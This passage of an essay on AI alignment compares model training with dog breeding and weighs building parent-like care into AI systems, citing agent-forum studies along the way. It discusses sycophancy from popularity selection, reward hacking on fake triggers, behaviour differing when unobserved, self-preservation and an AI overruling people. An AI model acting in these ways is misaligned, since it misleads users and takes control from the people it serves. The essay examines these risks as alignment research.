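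*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Moltbook. It found that agents ignored feedback, didn't adapt to the agents they talked to, and never kept their influence for long, which it attributes to the lack of a shared social memory. Human involvement makes both studies harder to interpret. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) cites research suggesting that only a minority of active agents were autonomous, so people hoping to make money may have been behind many of the token posts.

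Repeated copying can also change a message. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), models passed texts along a chain 100 times. Human readers found the resulting texts more polished and credible, even though the texts had lost facts, points of view and emotional force. A story about a mother's grief might therefore keep its moral but convey little of her grief after so many copies.

dynomight is probably right that being easy to copy and being good for people are different things, but there is little evidence yet that messages on a forum change what models value. For most models, such messages leave the weights as they were. The danger would be greater if developers trained new models on the forum's text, because a popular message could then outlast the conversation. Selection by customers may matter more. Vallinder and Hughes expect users and companies to favour agents that do their tasks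 well, and those agents' habits could then spread to later models.

### Breeding dogs and training models

Soares compares training with natural selection, which left people with motives that no longer produce many descendants. Other writers on AI alignment think selective breeding is a closer comparison, because a developer chooses the texts, tasks and scores, just as a dog breeder chooses which puppies to breed from and in what situations to judge them.

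On this view, we should judge dogs by how well they live with people, since breeders selected them for that, and not by whether they try to maximise their descendants. Most dogs live well with people. Dogs release oxytocin when they see human faces and have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. By the same reasoning, we should judge a model by how well it does what its developers selected for, and shouldn't expect it to pursue high scores in every situation.

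Breeders can remove parental care that natural selection would have preserved. A hen that sits on her eggs stops laying, so breeders have produced laying hens that seldom sit. A developer could similarly try to train out a tendency that models learned from human writing, such as self-preservation.

Developers also have advantages over breeders. A breeder has to wait for useful variation to appear, while a training program calculates a change for every weight. Pope argued that genes can't easily attach a motive to the concept of inclusive fitness, and the same is true of human welfare. A language model can already explain both concepts, so the remaining task is to connect the concept to what the model does. Hao and Ho's results suggest that fairly little training can make this connection, at least in written scenarios.

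The comparison with dog breeding is less reassuring about mistakes. Breeders have selected for aggression and produced fighting dogs, and for flat faces and produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Developers who select language models for popularity may similarly get models that flatter users. Breeders can also select only on the behavior they observe, so a dog that is gentle at home may still bite a stranger.

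Dogs also depend on people. A dog far cleverer than its owner might replace him with someone who would throw a ball all day. And training has side effects with no obvious parallel in breeding, such as when a narrow lesson changes a model's general behaviour.

Human learning may be a better comparison in some ways, since brains also seem to combine prediction with reward and adjust many connections at once. But parents can't choose what their baby will find rewarding, and people can enjoy bullying or cheating however they grew up. Developers can decide never to reward either, which makes them more like breeders, with the same responsibility for choosing well.

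### Could developers build in a parent's care?

Some people interested in AI alignment have suggested giving AI systems something like a parent's care for a child. Feedback teaches a model to do what its raters approve of, which is less useful if the model becomes so capable that they can no longer judge its work. Parental care is an attractive alternative because most parents look after a baby even though it is much weaker than they are and can't judge their work, repay them or punish neglect. If the direct genetic account is right about babies, though, giving a machine that kind of care may take more than text and feedback.

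Even supporters concede that nobody knows how to build such a motive. The research on mice suggests that it would need at least a trigger, a reward for responding to it, and something to restrain competing impulses. The first difficulty is that imitations can set off the trigger. A reader of dynomight mentions birds that neglect their own eggs to look after enormous fake ones. An AI system that found smiling faces rewarding might likewise prefer producing pictures of them to making real people smile. A reward tied to the concept of a person's welfare would be harder to fool, but the developers would have to make sure the system's concept matched their own.

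Parental care is also selective. Human mothers sometimes abandon a newborn when they have too little help, and devoted parents may harm other people's children to benefit their own. Developers would have to decide whether the system's "child" was its user, its owner or everyone. The system might even care for its own successors, which resemble offspring more closely than people do.

Another objection is that good parents overrule their children. Taking scissors from a toddler is kind, but adults would not want a machine to overrule them about their jobs, diets or marriages. A mother rat loses interest in retrieving her pups once they can run around, and human parents gradually let their children decide for themselves. A machine that never did so might keep people safe and comfortable but give them little say over their own lives.

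Parental care fails in some families even though it has a long evolutionary history. Relatives or neighbours can sometimes step in when a parent neglects a child, but nobody might be able to if a very powerful AI system neglected people.

Developers could start with simple, much less powerful agents, training one group only on raters' approval and giving a second group an additional reward whenever a weaker partner's condition improved. Both groups would then meet partners who needed help in an unfamiliar way, with no rater watching and an easier task available. If the second group helped more, the additional reward would have added something that approval did not. If both groups helped equally, approval would have been enough to teach this limited kind of care.
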